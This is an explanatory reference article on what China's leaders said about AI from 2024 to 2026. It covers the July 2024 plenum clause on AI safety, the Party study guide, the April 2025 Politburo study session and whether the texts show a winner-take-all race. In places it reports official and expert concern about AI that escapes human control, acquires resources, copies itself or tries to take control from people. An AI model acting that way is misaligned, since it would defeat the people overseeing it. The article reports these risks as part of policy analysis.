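# What China's leaders said about AI, 2024–2026, and whether it describes a race to be won

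## How China's leaders speak about AI and how their words are reported

Since the middle of 2024, China's top leaders have written artificial intelligence (AI) into a decision of the ruling Communist Party, the government's annual report and the national plan for 2026–2030. They have also studied it behind closed doors and talked about it to scientists, provincial chiefs and foreign guests. Readers abroad tend to search these texts for signs of whether the leaders think the first country to build very powerful AI takes everything, or whether they want more ordinary things from it, such as better factories, chips that no foreign government can cut off, and a larger say in world affairs.

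The meaning of a statement depends heavily on who said it, to whom, and who wrote it down. Most of what the public knows of Xi Jinping's remarks on AI comes from a state news agency's summaries, often in translation.

### Who speaks, and which texts bind officials

Xi is general secretary of the Party, president of the state and chairman of the Central Military Commission. The Politburo, a group of about two dozen leaders, ranks below him, and its top seven members form its Standing Committee. Li Qiang, the premier, ranks second and runs the State Council, China's cabinet. The vice-premiers each oversee some of the ministries and often speak for China at foreign meetings. Ding Xuexiang is the most senior of them. When Li or Ding talks about AI, officials take it as an application of Xi's line, so what the speaker adds or leaves out is usually the part worth noting.

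Officials treat decisions and recommendations of the Central Committee as the most authoritative texts, though no official table ranks leaders' texts. The Central Committee is the Party body of some two hundred full members that meets in a plenum about once a year. In October 2025 it adopted recommendations for the next five-year plan, and Xi told the members that these were a "programmatic document" (纲领性文件) and that studying them was a major political task for the whole Party and country. The speech is in the Beijing education commission's (北京市教委) *2026年两委机关理论学习摘编* (2026), a reader for its own staff. In a statement that Fujian province's drug regulator (福建省药品监督管理局) reprinted in *理论学习参考* (2026), Xi also described how the Party wrote the recommendations. The Politburo set up a drafting group in January 2025, led by Xi, with Li Qiang, Wang Huning, Cai Qi and Ding Xuexiang as his deputies. These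 are five of the seven men on the Standing Committee, so most of the people who could overrule a clause on AI in such a document have already seen it.

The State Council then drafts the plan from the recommendations, and the legislature, the National People's Congress, adopts it, as it did in March 2026. In a speech to provincial and ministerial chiefs, *在省部级主要领导干部学习贯彻党的二十届四中全会精神专题研讨班上的讲话*, Xi (2026) counted fourteen such plans since 1949 and called them an important political advantage of the Chinese system. The plans are binding because ministries and provinces have to write their own plans to match.

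The Government Work Report, which the premier reads to the legislature every March, is more practical and shorter-lived, listing what the government plans to do that year. A readout, the published summary of a closed meeting, sets no budget and has no legal force, but it carries weight because it gives Xi's own view of a single subject. Politically, officials probably heed a readout more than the premier's report, though the report is more likely to assign a task to someone in particular. Speeches to foreign audiences bind Chinese officials least. They are good evidence of how the leaders want other countries to see China, but weaker evidence of what a ministry will do next.

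### Inside a study session

The Politburo has held two "collective study sessions" (集体学习) on AI, in 2018 and April 2025. Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, held the first collective study session in December 2002, on the constitution. The sessions now take place roughly every six weeks, usually on the afternoon of a full Politburo meeting, according to a translator's note in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

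Preparation for a Politburo collective study session starts months ahead, with the topic. According to Gore (2020), *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions*, Politburo members may propose topics from the fields they oversee, and the Party's General Office, its policy commissions and the main policy institutes may submit others. Gore presumes that the general secretary decides, and Hart (2021), *The CCP’s Shifting Priorities*, thinks so too, though neither has documentary proof. Hart adds that Xi chairs many of the commissions that submit topics, which lets him influence both the proposals and the choice.

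The fullest account of how the lectures are then prepared dates from Hu's time. Lu (2007), in *The Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo*, describes ministries assembling research teams, sometimes several competing for the job, and giving them about three months to write the lecture. The General Office and the Central Committee's Policy Research Office check the final text. Officials then sit through two or three full rehearsals and correct the lecturer's volume, tone and pace. One scholar who lectured in 2004 reported four months of work for a 45-minute talk. The routine seems to have continued under Xi. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology, mentions a professor who needed more than three months to prepare for a session in 2013. Its anonymous contributor concludes that organisers look for a lecturer who will deliver what Xi expects. That may be a little strong,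 but a lecture rehearsed so often is very unlikely to contain surprises.

The session normally takes place in Huairen Hall, inside Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing. Members sit around an oval table in order of rank, with the general secretary at the far end and the lecturer facing him. It lasts about two hours, with a lecture of some 80 minutes, 30 minutes of questions and discussion, and 10 minutes of closing remarks by the general secretary. Xi has loosened the format by bringing in more officials and business executives as speakers, holding some sessions without a lecturer, and taking the Politburo on field trips. Gore judges that the sessions have become more a place for "policy signalling or political charade" than for learning. Both AI sessions kept to the older format, with a professor lecturing.

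Xinhua, the state news agency, publishes its readout the same day or the next, in a form that hardly varies. The headline is a string of Xi's phrases. One sentence names the lecturer, and another records that the members listened carefully and held a discussion. The rest covers Xi's points, one per paragraph, each opening with "Xi stressed" or "Xi pointed out".

The public learns who lectured but not what he said. It never sees the slides or the questions, or learns who asked them. If a Politburo member doubted the line on AI, no published text would show it. The nearest substitute is a 2018 lecture that Tan, then deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave to a different audience, the standing committee of the legislature. It appears in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*. The lecture opens by crediting Xi with pointing out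 the direction for AI, which gives some idea of the tone.

### What *Qiushi* prints afterwards

Sometimes a fuller version of Xi's remarks comes out later in *Qiushi* (求是, "Seeking Truth"), the Central Committee's journal. By custom, every issue leads with a piece under Xi's name. According to World Journal (世界新聞網), in *習近平《求是》刊文 全面鋪陳6大未來產業*, editors mostly excerpt it from an earlier speech, choosing one that fits current priorities. The delay can be a few months or several years. Xi's remarks to a study session on Marxist political economy on 23 November 2015 did not appear until 15 August 2020. The editors do not always print the whole speech. When *Qiushi* published an article from Xi's December 2025 speech to the annual conference on the economy, *《求是》杂志发表习近平总书记重要文章《当前经济工作的重点任务》* (2026), by Xinhua (新华社), described it as one part (一部分) of what he had said.

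Xinhua's first summary of a 2026 speech by Xi lacked the specific risks, policy measures and warnings that appeared in the version *Qiushi* printed four months later. The speech was for a Politburo study session on 30 January about "industries of the future", which range from quantum technology and fusion energy to embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through robots and other machines. On risk, Xinhua's readout said only that officials should "guard against related risks". The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington gives the readout in Chinese and English in *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十四次集体学习时强调 发挥比较优势 坚持稳中求进 推动我国未来产业发展不断取得新突破* (2026). In the *Qiushi* version, *前瞻布局和发展未来产业*, Xi (2026) lists technology slipping out of control (技术失控) as the first risk, followed by breaches of ethics and misuse of data. He also calls for "extraordinary measures" (超常规措施) against technological chokepoints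 and warns local governments against chasing fashionable projects and burning money.

Xinhua's editors cut remarks expressing alarm and ambition, and a complaint about waste, from the same ten or so minutes of talk, so they do not seem to have been trying to hide any one thing. But a topic's absence from a readout is poor evidence that it was not discussed. The *Qiushi* version also has limits, since outsiders cannot tell which words Xi spoke on the day and what an editor added or removed in the spring.

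The publication date also matters. On 1 June 2026, the day the article came out, the industry minister Li Lecheng published a piece on the same theme in the Party's main newspaper, and its foreign affairs column urged China and the United States to make AI a new field of cooperation. World Journal interpreted these pieces together as a second round of political mobilisation at home, accompanied by a friendly gesture to Washington.

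### From Xi's mouth to a ministry's plan

After a readout is published, the Party uses it in its political study system. The reader for education officials in Beijing and the booklet from Fujian's drug regulator both came out of that system. Beijing Institute of Technology's *5月份全校师生理论学习指南* (2025), another example, is a notice to every Party committee in the university that sets the month's reading for staff and students. The readout of the April 2025 AI session is third among its twelve compulsory items, between a speech to model workers and a Politburo meeting on the economy. The optional list includes an essay by Gao Wen, the computer scientist who lectured at the 2018 session, on how to understand Xi's statements about AI.

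Ministries do the same, with more at stake. Hart notes that after a session on intellectual property in November 2020, the head of the national patent office led his cadres in studying Xi's remarks. In June 2021 the industry ministry and the internet regulator issued guidance on blockchain, the technology behind shared digital ledgers, and cited Xi's speech to a session about twenty months earlier, in October 2019.

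Party media repeat leaders' phrases after a speech. Xi told an audience in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that AI, like a fabled thousand-*li* horse, should run both fast and steadily. Two days later, *Qiushi*'s website (求是网) used the phrase as the headline of an unsigned commentary, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), which explains what "fast" and "steady" require of companies and regulators.

According to Lu, General Office staff told Chinese reporters in Hu's time that the sessions did far more for carrying out policy than for improving decisions. Lu also says that groups with an agenda treat a session's topic as an endorsement and use it to legitimise their aims. When an agency quotes Xi on AI in a budget request, this shows that the phrase is useful, but it is only weak evidence that Xi meant what the agency takes it to mean.

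### The first AI session, October 2018

Most of the vocabulary in the leaders' 2024–2026 texts on AI was already in place before then. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the *Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. Its best-known line says that China should be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030.

Fifteen months later, on 31 October 2018, the Politburo held its first study session on AI. Gao Wen, then a professor at Peking University and a member of the committee advising on the 2017 plan, gave the lecture. DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, published a full translation of the readout as *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018). In the readout, Xi calls AI a strategic technology that is leading a new industrial revolution and already affecting the structure of international politics and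 economics. He tells the Politburo that developing AI faster is a "strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global competition over science and technology. "The initiative" (主动权) is a stock phrase in Party writing for setting the pace rather than reacting to others. Xi wants China to be in the front ranks of AI theory, hold the "high ground" in core technologies, and control those technologies itself.

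That is the language of competition, but most of the readout is about other things, such as what AI should do for manufacturing, schools, hospitals, care for the elderly and disabled, city management and policing. Xi counts China's large stock of data and huge market as its advantages and wants demand and the market to steer the research.

The best-known image of the day was the "lead goose" (头雁), which in the readout stands for AI. English readers will easily mistake it for China leading the world's nations. Huanqiu (环球网) explains in *人工智能的“头雁”效应* that the lead goose breaks the wind for the flock, and that AI does the same for manufacturing, farming, medicine and other fields. Its example is a steel mill in Liaoning province where, by its account, digital systems raised labour productivity by 65 per cent.

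Near the end, Xi asks officials to analyse and prevent potential risks and to make sure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable (安全可靠可控). The surrounding text concerns the people's interests, national security, law and ethics. Nothing in the passage suggests that he means machines that pursue their own aims, though nothing rules that out. Xi used the phrase again in Shanghai in July 2026.

By that month, AI was still the only frontier technology to have had two Politburo study sessions, United Daily News (聯合新聞網) noted in *「人工智能」主題 兩次進入中共中央政治局的集體學習議程* (2026).

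### How translation changes the apparent message

The word 安全 covers both "safety" and "security", and Chinese has no everyday way to mark the difference. DigiChina's translators wrote "secure, reliable, and controllable" in 2018. CSET's translated the same three adjectives in the April 2025 readout as "safety, reliability, and controllability". A reader comparing the two translations could conclude that Xi's concern had shifted from state security to accidents, although the Chinese wording had not changed. His concern may have shifted, but the evidence would have to come from the surrounding sentences. "Controllable" also has two meanings: in 安全可靠可控 it refers to keeping the technology under control, while in 自主可控 ("independent and controllable"), a phrase officials apply to chips and software, it means that no foreign supplier can cut China off.

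Official English versions can also soften the Chinese. In the January 2026 readout, Xi speaks of 抢占制高点, a military image that CSIS translates as "seizing the high ground" in science, technology and industry. Xinhua's own English report, *Xi urges breakthroughs in development of industries of the future* (2026), has "gaining a competitive edge" instead. CSIS's translation is closer to the Chinese, but Party writers use the phrase so freely, about so many industries, that taking it literally would overstate it. In 2018, DigiChina's editors similarly remarked that state media gave much less detail in English than in Chinese. The headline of that year's report in the state newspaper *China Daily*, *Advance AI to spur economy, Xi urges* (Cao, 2018), has only the economic half of the message.

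Another term is 新型举国体制, the "new whole-nation system" for mobilising resources, which CSET translates as "new structure for leveraging national capabilities", CSIS as "new national system", and Xinhua as "new system for nationwide mobilization of resources". In the official definition that World Journal quotes, the state coordinates and draws in market mechanisms to break specific technological chokepoints. This leaves companies a good deal of room, though the term may remind an American reader of the Manhattan Project. The word "new" (新型) distinguishes the system from the planned economy, and translations that drop it lose that distinction.

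### What a winner-take-all view would look like in print

Many people in the AI industry expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and then superintelligence, which would far surpass them. Some of them think the contest to build such AI is winner-take-all, meaning that whoever gets there first gains an advantage that others can never overcome. They usually argue that such a system could do AI research itself, so a lead of a few months would grow instead of shrinking. It might also give its owner a decisive military advantage before anyone could respond. Sceptics reply that methods leak, followers copy cheaply, and new technology takes years to change an economy, whoever invents it.

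The five markers below are ways that leaders who held the winner-take-all view would have reason to speak and act. They are this reference's own test for that view and do not come from any Chinese text.

1. A named decisive technology. The speaker singles out one capability, such as AGI, as the thing that settles the contest. Calling AI "strategic" is too general to count.
2. A lasting prize for the first. The speaker claims that the leader's advantage will be permanent, or that those who come second cannot catch up.
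3. Urgency tied to a date or a rival. "Seize the opportunity" is routine in Party prose. A deadline for the decisive capability, or a warning that a particular country is about to reach it, would be more telling.
4. Readiness to give up safety for speed. The speaker accepts, openly or by dropping earlier conditions, more risk in exchange for arriving sooner.
5. Resources concentrated on one or a few developers. Money, chips and talent go to a national champion or a single project, at the expense of wide use.

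The markers have to distinguish the winner-take-all view from two others that can sound much like it. In the first, a government may want to be ahead in AI as it wants to be ahead in cars or batteries, because a lead brings income, influence over standards and some military benefit, while a lag does some harm but can be made up later. In the second, a government fears dependence and is trying to catch up. It wants chips and software that no rival can withhold, and could accept second place once it had them.

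All three outlooks would lead a government to spend heavily on chips and tell officials to hurry, so calls to do so are very weak evidence for any one of them. The second and fourth markers separate the outlooks best, since only someone who thinks the prize is both huge and permanent has a strong reason to sacrifice safety for it. However, a leader who believed in such a prize might well keep quiet about it in public, and the test would miss this.

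The 2017 and 2018 texts score low on this test. They describe AI as a broad strategic technology, valuable for what it does for other industries. The goal is "the initiative", which a country can lose and win back. The State Council did set a date, 2030, for leadership in innovation, but this meant leadership across the whole field rather than a single invention. In the readout, Xi makes safety a condition of development and refers to AI companies in the plural. The rivalry in these texts is a matter of degree, and the demand that core technologies be in China's own hands adds a strong element of defensive catching-up. The readout also predates ChatGPT by four years. Few governments in 2018 had reason to treat AGI as a practical matter, so its absence from Xi's remarks that autumn is weak evidence of what he thought later.

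## The Third Plenum decision of July 2024 and its sentence on AI safety

The Central Committee put AI safety into a Party decision at its Third Plenum in July 2024, six years after the first study session on AI. By custom, the third plenum of each five-year term deals with economic reform. The decision, adopted on 18 July, has sixty numbered items on subjects from childbirth subsidies to joint military command, and the Central Committee wants all of them done by 2029. The official English version is the CPC Central Committee's *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024). The clause on AI safety is twelve characters long in Chinese and comes at the end of item 51.

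### Where the clause stands

The decision's sentence on AI safety is 建立人工智能安全监管制度. In the official English, the Party will "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". "Oversight" is a little soft for 监管, the ordinary word for what a regulator does to banks or drug makers. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, translates the sentence more literally in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system."

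Item 51 is about public security and belongs to the decision's chapter on national security. In the bilingual text on 求是网, it begins with major emergencies, command structures and disaster relief, then covers workplace accidents, food and drug safety, and monitoring and early warning for biological hazards. The first half of its last sentence is about cybersecurity and the second half is about AI. Item 50 is about national security law and risk monitoring in general, and item 52 covers neighbourhood governance, public complaints and organised crime.

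Sheehan concludes from the neighbouring items that the drafters had in mind large-scale threats to public safety, comparable to natural disasters, industrial accidents or epidemics. He is confident that they did not mean chatbot output, because they dealt with generative AI elsewhere. The verbs in item 51 support his reading. The drafters use "establish" (建立) only for the AI system, and "improve" or "strengthen" for every other system on the list. The internet regulator had by then been enforcing rules on AI-generated content for almost a year, so the Party hardly needed to establish censorship of chatbots.

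The sentence's placement is much weaker evidence about which AI accidents the drafters feared. The sentence also covers cybersecurity, so a ministry could satisfy it by addressing hacked models and leaked data without considering a system that escapes human control.

The passage on generative AI is in item 40, in the chapter on culture, where the Central Committee promises to "improve the mechanisms for developing and managing generative artificial intelligence". The same item calls for unified management of news and online opinion and for the protection of minors on the internet, and the surrounding items concern ideological work and China's image abroad. AI also appears in item 8, on "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for growth driven by advanced technology. That item lists AI second among eight strategic industries, which include next-generation information technology, aerospace,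 new materials, biomedicine and quantum technology.

The decision treats AI as an industry to promote, a medium to control and a hazard to regulate, in three chapters that different parts of the bureaucracy would implement. These passages don't mention AGI, and item 8 doesn't rank AI above the other seven industries, which is quite different from the winner-take-all view.

### How the Party's study guide explains it

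After a plenum, the Party publishes companion volumes to show officials how to read the text. *100 Questions for Study and Guidance*, from CSIS's translation project Interpret: China, gives excerpts from one of these volumes, with the Chinese and the translation side by side. Two publishing houses compiled the guide, one under the Party's Propaganda Department and the other under its Organization Department, which manages officials' careers. Question 97 is about why the country needs a regulatory system for AI safety.

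The compilers begin with vocabulary from 2018, again calling AI the "lead goose" and saying that Xi wants it safe, reliable and controllable. They then give three reasons for the new system, and only the first is mainly about danger.

The compilers give the speed of AI's progress as their reason. They warn that AI may change the structure of employment, disrupt law and social ethics, infringe on privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. They want regulators to act in advance and minimize the risks. Their list does not include machines escaping control, AI-designed weapons or mass deaths.

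The compilers use 通用人工智能, the standard Chinese term for AGI, to mean the large models and generative AI already on the market, and they call recent progress a milestone in the field's history. Searching the Chinese text for AGI would therefore produce a misleading match here. CSIS's translators sensibly wrote "general AI".

The sentence that foreign readers noticed is in the second reason. It states that China must learn from past cases of "development first, governance later", recognise that a disruptive technology may carry unforeseeable risks, and "abandon the pursuit of extensive growth at the expense of safety" (摒弃以牺牲安全为代价的粗放增长). Officials should develop and govern the technology at the same time.

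Chinese economists use the word 粗放, "extensive", for growth that comes from adding labour, land and capital with little care for efficiency. An official would associate it with unsafe coal mines and dirty steel mills, and "development first, governance later" is close to an older slogan against polluting first and cleaning up afterwards. Under question 17, the guide also tells regions not to rush into new industries and create bubbles. The sentence about AI is part of this general call for careful growth. The guide does not propose slowing AI down, and a translation such as "uninhibited growth" makes the sentence sound more like a restriction on AI research than it is.

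Still, the Party used this manual to tell officials not to trade safety for growth in AI, at a time when China was behind the United States. Leaders who believed that a few months' lead would be decisive would have had good reason to leave the sentence out.

The third reason is diplomatic. The compilers note that the United States has set AI safety standards, the European Union has written regulations and Britain has held a summit. They say China should act as a responsible major country, "strengthen leadership" in global AI governance and oppose "small yard, high fence" (小院高墙), the American term for US technology restrictions. A domestic safety regime would therefore give China standing abroad and an argument against export controls.

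The compilers use the language of great-power rivalry only in other questions. Under question 22, on supply chains, they write that China's complete range of industries supports "victory in the contest among major powers", and they complain that foreigners still hold some key technologies. To reduce this dependence, they want to make integrated circuits, machine tools and basic software "independent and controllable".

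It is unclear how directly Xi was involved in any of this. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, said in her 2024 talk *AI Policy in China* that Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee co-edited the official study materials. CSIS credits the *100 Questions* to the two publishing houses. The Party issued more than one companion book, so both may be right about different volumes. Listing Xi as an editor would give a book authority, but it would not show that he drafted the answer on AI.

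### Was Xi an AI "doomer"?

In August 2024 *The Economist* ran the headline "Is Xi Jinping an AI doomer?" "Doomer" is AI industry slang for someone who expects advanced AI to kill or permanently disempower humanity. No one could cite a public statement in which Xi had predicted this, so the argument was about what to infer from the clause, the guide and the people around him.

Much of the case for the label rests on scientists the leadership listens to. Gao Wen, who lectured to the Politburo in 2018, co-wrote a 2021 paper about AGI that improves itself until it far surpasses human abilities, arguing that without sufficient countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a Turing Award winner and perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, was a co-author of an October 2023 paper that warned of human extinction. Xi later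 wrote him a letter to mark his twenty years of work in China. Yi Zeng signed both the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and a public statement on the risk of extinction, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a compilation by MIRI, an American institute that has warned for years about superintelligence.

Sheehan adds that such people have more influence in Beijing than their counterparts do in Washington. Company executives dominate the AI debate in the United States, while in China academics fill the government's advisory bodies and help draft policy.

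These scientists disagree with each other, though. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai, weeks before the plenum, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Lab, argued for shifting research urgently towards safety. Their access to leaders is also weak evidence of what those leaders think. In *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville 2024), Alex Colville asked Sheehan what these men in their sixties, few of them with technical training, understood about AI. Sheehan replied that "we don't really know".

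The change in official wording is better evidence. In 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry wrote that AI should always be under human control, but this was only one ministry's soft guidance. In October 2023 Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of China's principles for other countries, which used nearly the same words. Sheehan called the July 2024 clause the first direct reference to AI safety, in the sense of public safety, in a document at that level. A follow-up article in *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, called for research into "frontier safety technology" and into keeping general-purpose large models controllable. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) also reported that both Politburo members and scientists had recently acknowledged that AI could be disastrous for humanity.

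Those who doubted the label could point to the study guide's mentions of jobs, privacy and ethics, and to the rest of the plenum. The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024), from the commentary site of an Australian security think tank, argued that Xi was frustrated with the slow pace of innovation and had focused the meeting on speeding it up. He wanted technology, including AI, that would produce leaps in productivity. Sheehan, usually cited on the other side, judged that the leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States as about safety. He noted that Chinese policy advisers like to repeat an old Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

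Diplomacy is another possible motive. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI at Britain's summit in November 2023, and Sheehan observed that signing gave Beijing a place in the discussions whether or not its leaders shared the concern. The guide's third reason for regulating AI fits this explanation well.

The 2024 texts are good evidence that the Party leadership had accepted large-scale AI accidents as something the state should regulate, but weak evidence that Xi expected catastrophe. The twelve-character clause is a collective text, and its official explanation is about milder harms. *Building an Artificial Intelligence Governance System with Chinese Characteristics*, a 2025 article by Li, a Central Party School professor, in a Party theory journal, cites the clause and warns of technology "spinning out of control and backfiring on humanity", though most of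 the article is about biased algorithms, privacy and unclear liability. Xi's own published remarks on loss of control date from 2026. They show what he was willing to say then, and it would be a mistake to use them to interpret the 2024 clause.

Whether Xi was a doomer also reveals less about racing than both camps tended to assume. A leader who fears AGI must believe that it is possible and enormously powerful, and the winner-take-all view depends on the same beliefs. Sheehan made the related point that if extraordinarily powerful systems were near, the pressure to build them first would be immense. A frightened Xi could have decided to slow down, negotiate, or speed up, and nothing in the clause shows which.

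### What officials built on it

In August 2024, Sheehan suggested watching whether Beijing would create or empower an institution for advanced AI, like the safety institutes that Britain and the United States founded in 2023 to test new models. There were rumours of such an institution, and several agencies were competing to lead on AI governance.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing universities and laboratories, appeared in February 2025. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) called its emergence pivotal for the governance of advanced AI in China, but expected it to face substantial obstacles at home and growing tension abroad. As their title implies, the initiative came largely from the experts. The association deals with the most advanced models and gives foreign safety institutes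 a Chinese counterpart to talk to, but it has no regulatory powers and cannot make a company hand over a model for testing.

The national committee that writes cybersecurity standards published the AI Safety Governance Framework sooner, in September 2024. The framework covers risks ranging from leaked data and biased output to AI that acquires resources on its own, copies itself and tries to take control from people. The committee published a second version a year later. According to Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, the second version reflects growing concern over loss of control and over the abuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and alter.

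Both versions are nonbinding guidance. They cover advanced models directly, and because the committee also drafts technical standards, companies can use them to anticipate what regulators may ask for. They are only indirect evidence of what the leaders think. Sheehan and Singer describe the second version as the view of technical experts and policy advisers, who are much freer than Politburo members to speculate about runaway AI.

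The national emergency plan is closer to the leadership, because the Central Committee and the State Council issue it jointly. The revision they published in early 2025 lists AI safety alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. This follows naturally from item 51, which covers command structures and disaster relief. The plan instructs ministries and local governments to prepare and respond, and puts no duty on AI developers. The entry is also too brief to show whether it refers to a model escaping human control or something more like the failure of an AI system that runs a power grid. In April 2025, Xi also called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI.

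In December 2024 seventeen Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu AI, signed a pledge to test their models for safety. Singer saw in it a surprising consensus with American developers. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) was sceptical, and pointed to the requirements the same firms must meet before releasing a chatbot.

That obligation comes from the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Developers have to file their models with it and meet its standards. One set of standards, published in March 2025 and in force since that November, requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated at least once a month. It covers 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Ten of the seventeen signatories helped to draft it. China Media Project then asked three approved models, in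 English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two gave a stock answer about the government's good work and named no programme. The third, Alibaba's, recommended some and praised official policy.

These rules are binding and apply to the most advanced Chinese models as well as the weakest. But the compulsory test mostly covers what a model writes, so a model could pass it and still be able to help with a cyberattack. Chinese officials mean more than this by AI safety, as the Framework and the emergency plan show, but this is the part they enforce. Sheehan returned from Shanghai in 2024 struck by how hands-on the regulator still was, constantly testing models and adjusting what counted as unacceptable from week to week.

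The AI safety clause appears in item 51 alongside one on cybersecurity, and it entered statute through the Cybersecurity Law. The legislature's standing committee amended that law in October 2025, adding an article on AI that took effect on 1 January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting basic research and algorithms, building up training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety regulation. Unlike a standards committee's guidance, the law is binding, but the article covers only what the state will do. It sets no threshold, test or penalty specific to advanced models, and it lists support for AI before regulation.

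A general AI law could have filled the gap. The State Council had put one on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, and scholars had been circulating their own draft since August 2023. By September 2024 Sheehan thought the government had "pumped the brakes a bit". Officials told him that they preferred rules that were "small, fast, flexible" (小快灵). A recent reason was that China had issued its rules on AI-generated images and video five days before ChatGPT came out, and had to start again within months. Economic officials had also objected to the first draft of the 2023 rules on generative AI, and the regulator weakened it. In 2025 the State Council dropped the bill from its list, and that summer Li was still urging the authorities to speed up comprehensive legislation. Sheehan had guessed that the text of a law was at least two years away. That period ended in September 2026, and China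 still appears to have no general AI law.

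## The Politburo study session on AI of 25 April 2025

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its second collective study session on AI. The subject was "strengthening the development and regulation of artificial intelligence" (加强人工智能发展和监管). The first session, in 2018, was on the "current status and trends" of AI, so regulation was new in the title. The Central Committee had used the same word for regulation, 监管, nine months earlier in its clause on AI safety.

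Xinhua published the readout the next day. It runs to about a thousand characters, with six paragraphs on Xi's remarks, and specialists interpreted it very differently. *Forum*, by Webster, Loke and others at DigiChina, collected short responses from eight of them. One concluded that Xi had joined a contest for AI supremacy, and another that he hoped to win by putting AI to use, without racing for AGI. Others focused on his remarks about risk, or on how little he had said that was new.

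### The setting and the lecturer

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, had released models in December and January that impressed people well beyond China, and the country's top leaders were now paying attention to the company. By then, the United States and its allies had spent more than two years restricting China's access to advanced chips. ChinaTalk's anonymous contributor thinks DeepSeek was the obvious reason for the session. Trivium China also credits DeepSeek with pushing AI to the top of the technology agenda in *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025), a short note for its clients.

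The timing is consistent with DeepSeek having prompted the session. If the organisers started in January, the usual three months or so of drafting and rehearsal would have ended in April. But nobody outside the leadership knows when Xi chose the topic, and ChinaTalk offers other explanations, such as a wish to brief officials on new funding programmes. It also notes that the session came about two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, roughly the same interval as between AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol and the first AI session. By that pattern, the Politburo would have returned to AI around then even without DeepSeek.

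The lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University and formerly its president. He works on computer vision and pattern recognition, teaching machines to make sense of images and other signals. In 1986 he and his master's supervisor founded the first Chinese institute devoted to AI, according to the Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*. He also started a national contest for self-driving vehicles. People in that industry call the contest their Whampoa Military Academy, after the school that trained many of China's generals in the 1920s.

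Helen Toner, then director of strategy at CSET, took the choice of Zheng, an "old-school" researcher, as a sign that the Politburo had no special interest in language models and the other booming areas. Toner may be right, although organisers also pick lecturers for seniority and reliability. Zheng's work on robots and vehicles is also close to what Xi most often asks of AI, which is to improve industry. A lecture on AI that acts in the physical world would have suited that purpose better than one on chatbots.

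ChinaTalk also quotes Zheng calling AI a double-edged sword and saying that technology has caused "disasters for humanity" in the past. Since at least 2016 he has listed three great challenges for the field. The last, which he presented as a research goal, is to give machines self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their own behaviour. ChinaTalk compares Xi's chosen experts to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two eminent scientists who warn that AI could destroy humanity. The comparison fits Gao Wen fairly well, given his 2021 paper on AGI, but the evidence for Zheng is a few general remarks of a kind that most senior scientists make.

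### Gaps, chips and markets

In the first of the six paragraphs, Xi calls AI a strategic technology that is profoundly changing how people work and live. In 2018 he also said it was affecting the structure of international politics and economics, but the 2025 text omits this. He says China's overall strength in AI has made a "systematic leap", but weak points (短板弱项) remain in basic theory and key core technologies. He tells officials to face the gaps, redouble their efforts and keep a firm hold on the initiative in AI development and governance.

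CSET's translation omits the sentence identifying the weak points, probably by accident, and goes straight from the leap to an instruction to "face disparities head-on". The sentence appears in CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, which prints the Chinese beside the English, and in the official English version, Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025). CSET also added an introduction that begins with the importance of China "achieving superiority in AI". It then mentions the need for better domestic chips and software, but someone who skimmed it could miss that Xi was describing a country that needed to catch up.

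The readout's second paragraph is about how to catch up. Xi wants more basic research and a concentrated effort on "high-end chips, basic software and other core technologies". Basic software means the layers on which other programs run. The 2018 readout called for control over core technologies but did not mention chips. The goal now is a complete hardware and software system for AI that is 自主可控, meaning free of risky dependence on foreigners. CSET translates the term as "autonomously controllable" and Xinhua as "autonomous, controllable", which in an English text about AI can sound like a machine that controls itself. Xi also wants AI to change how scientists do research and so speed up discovery in every field.

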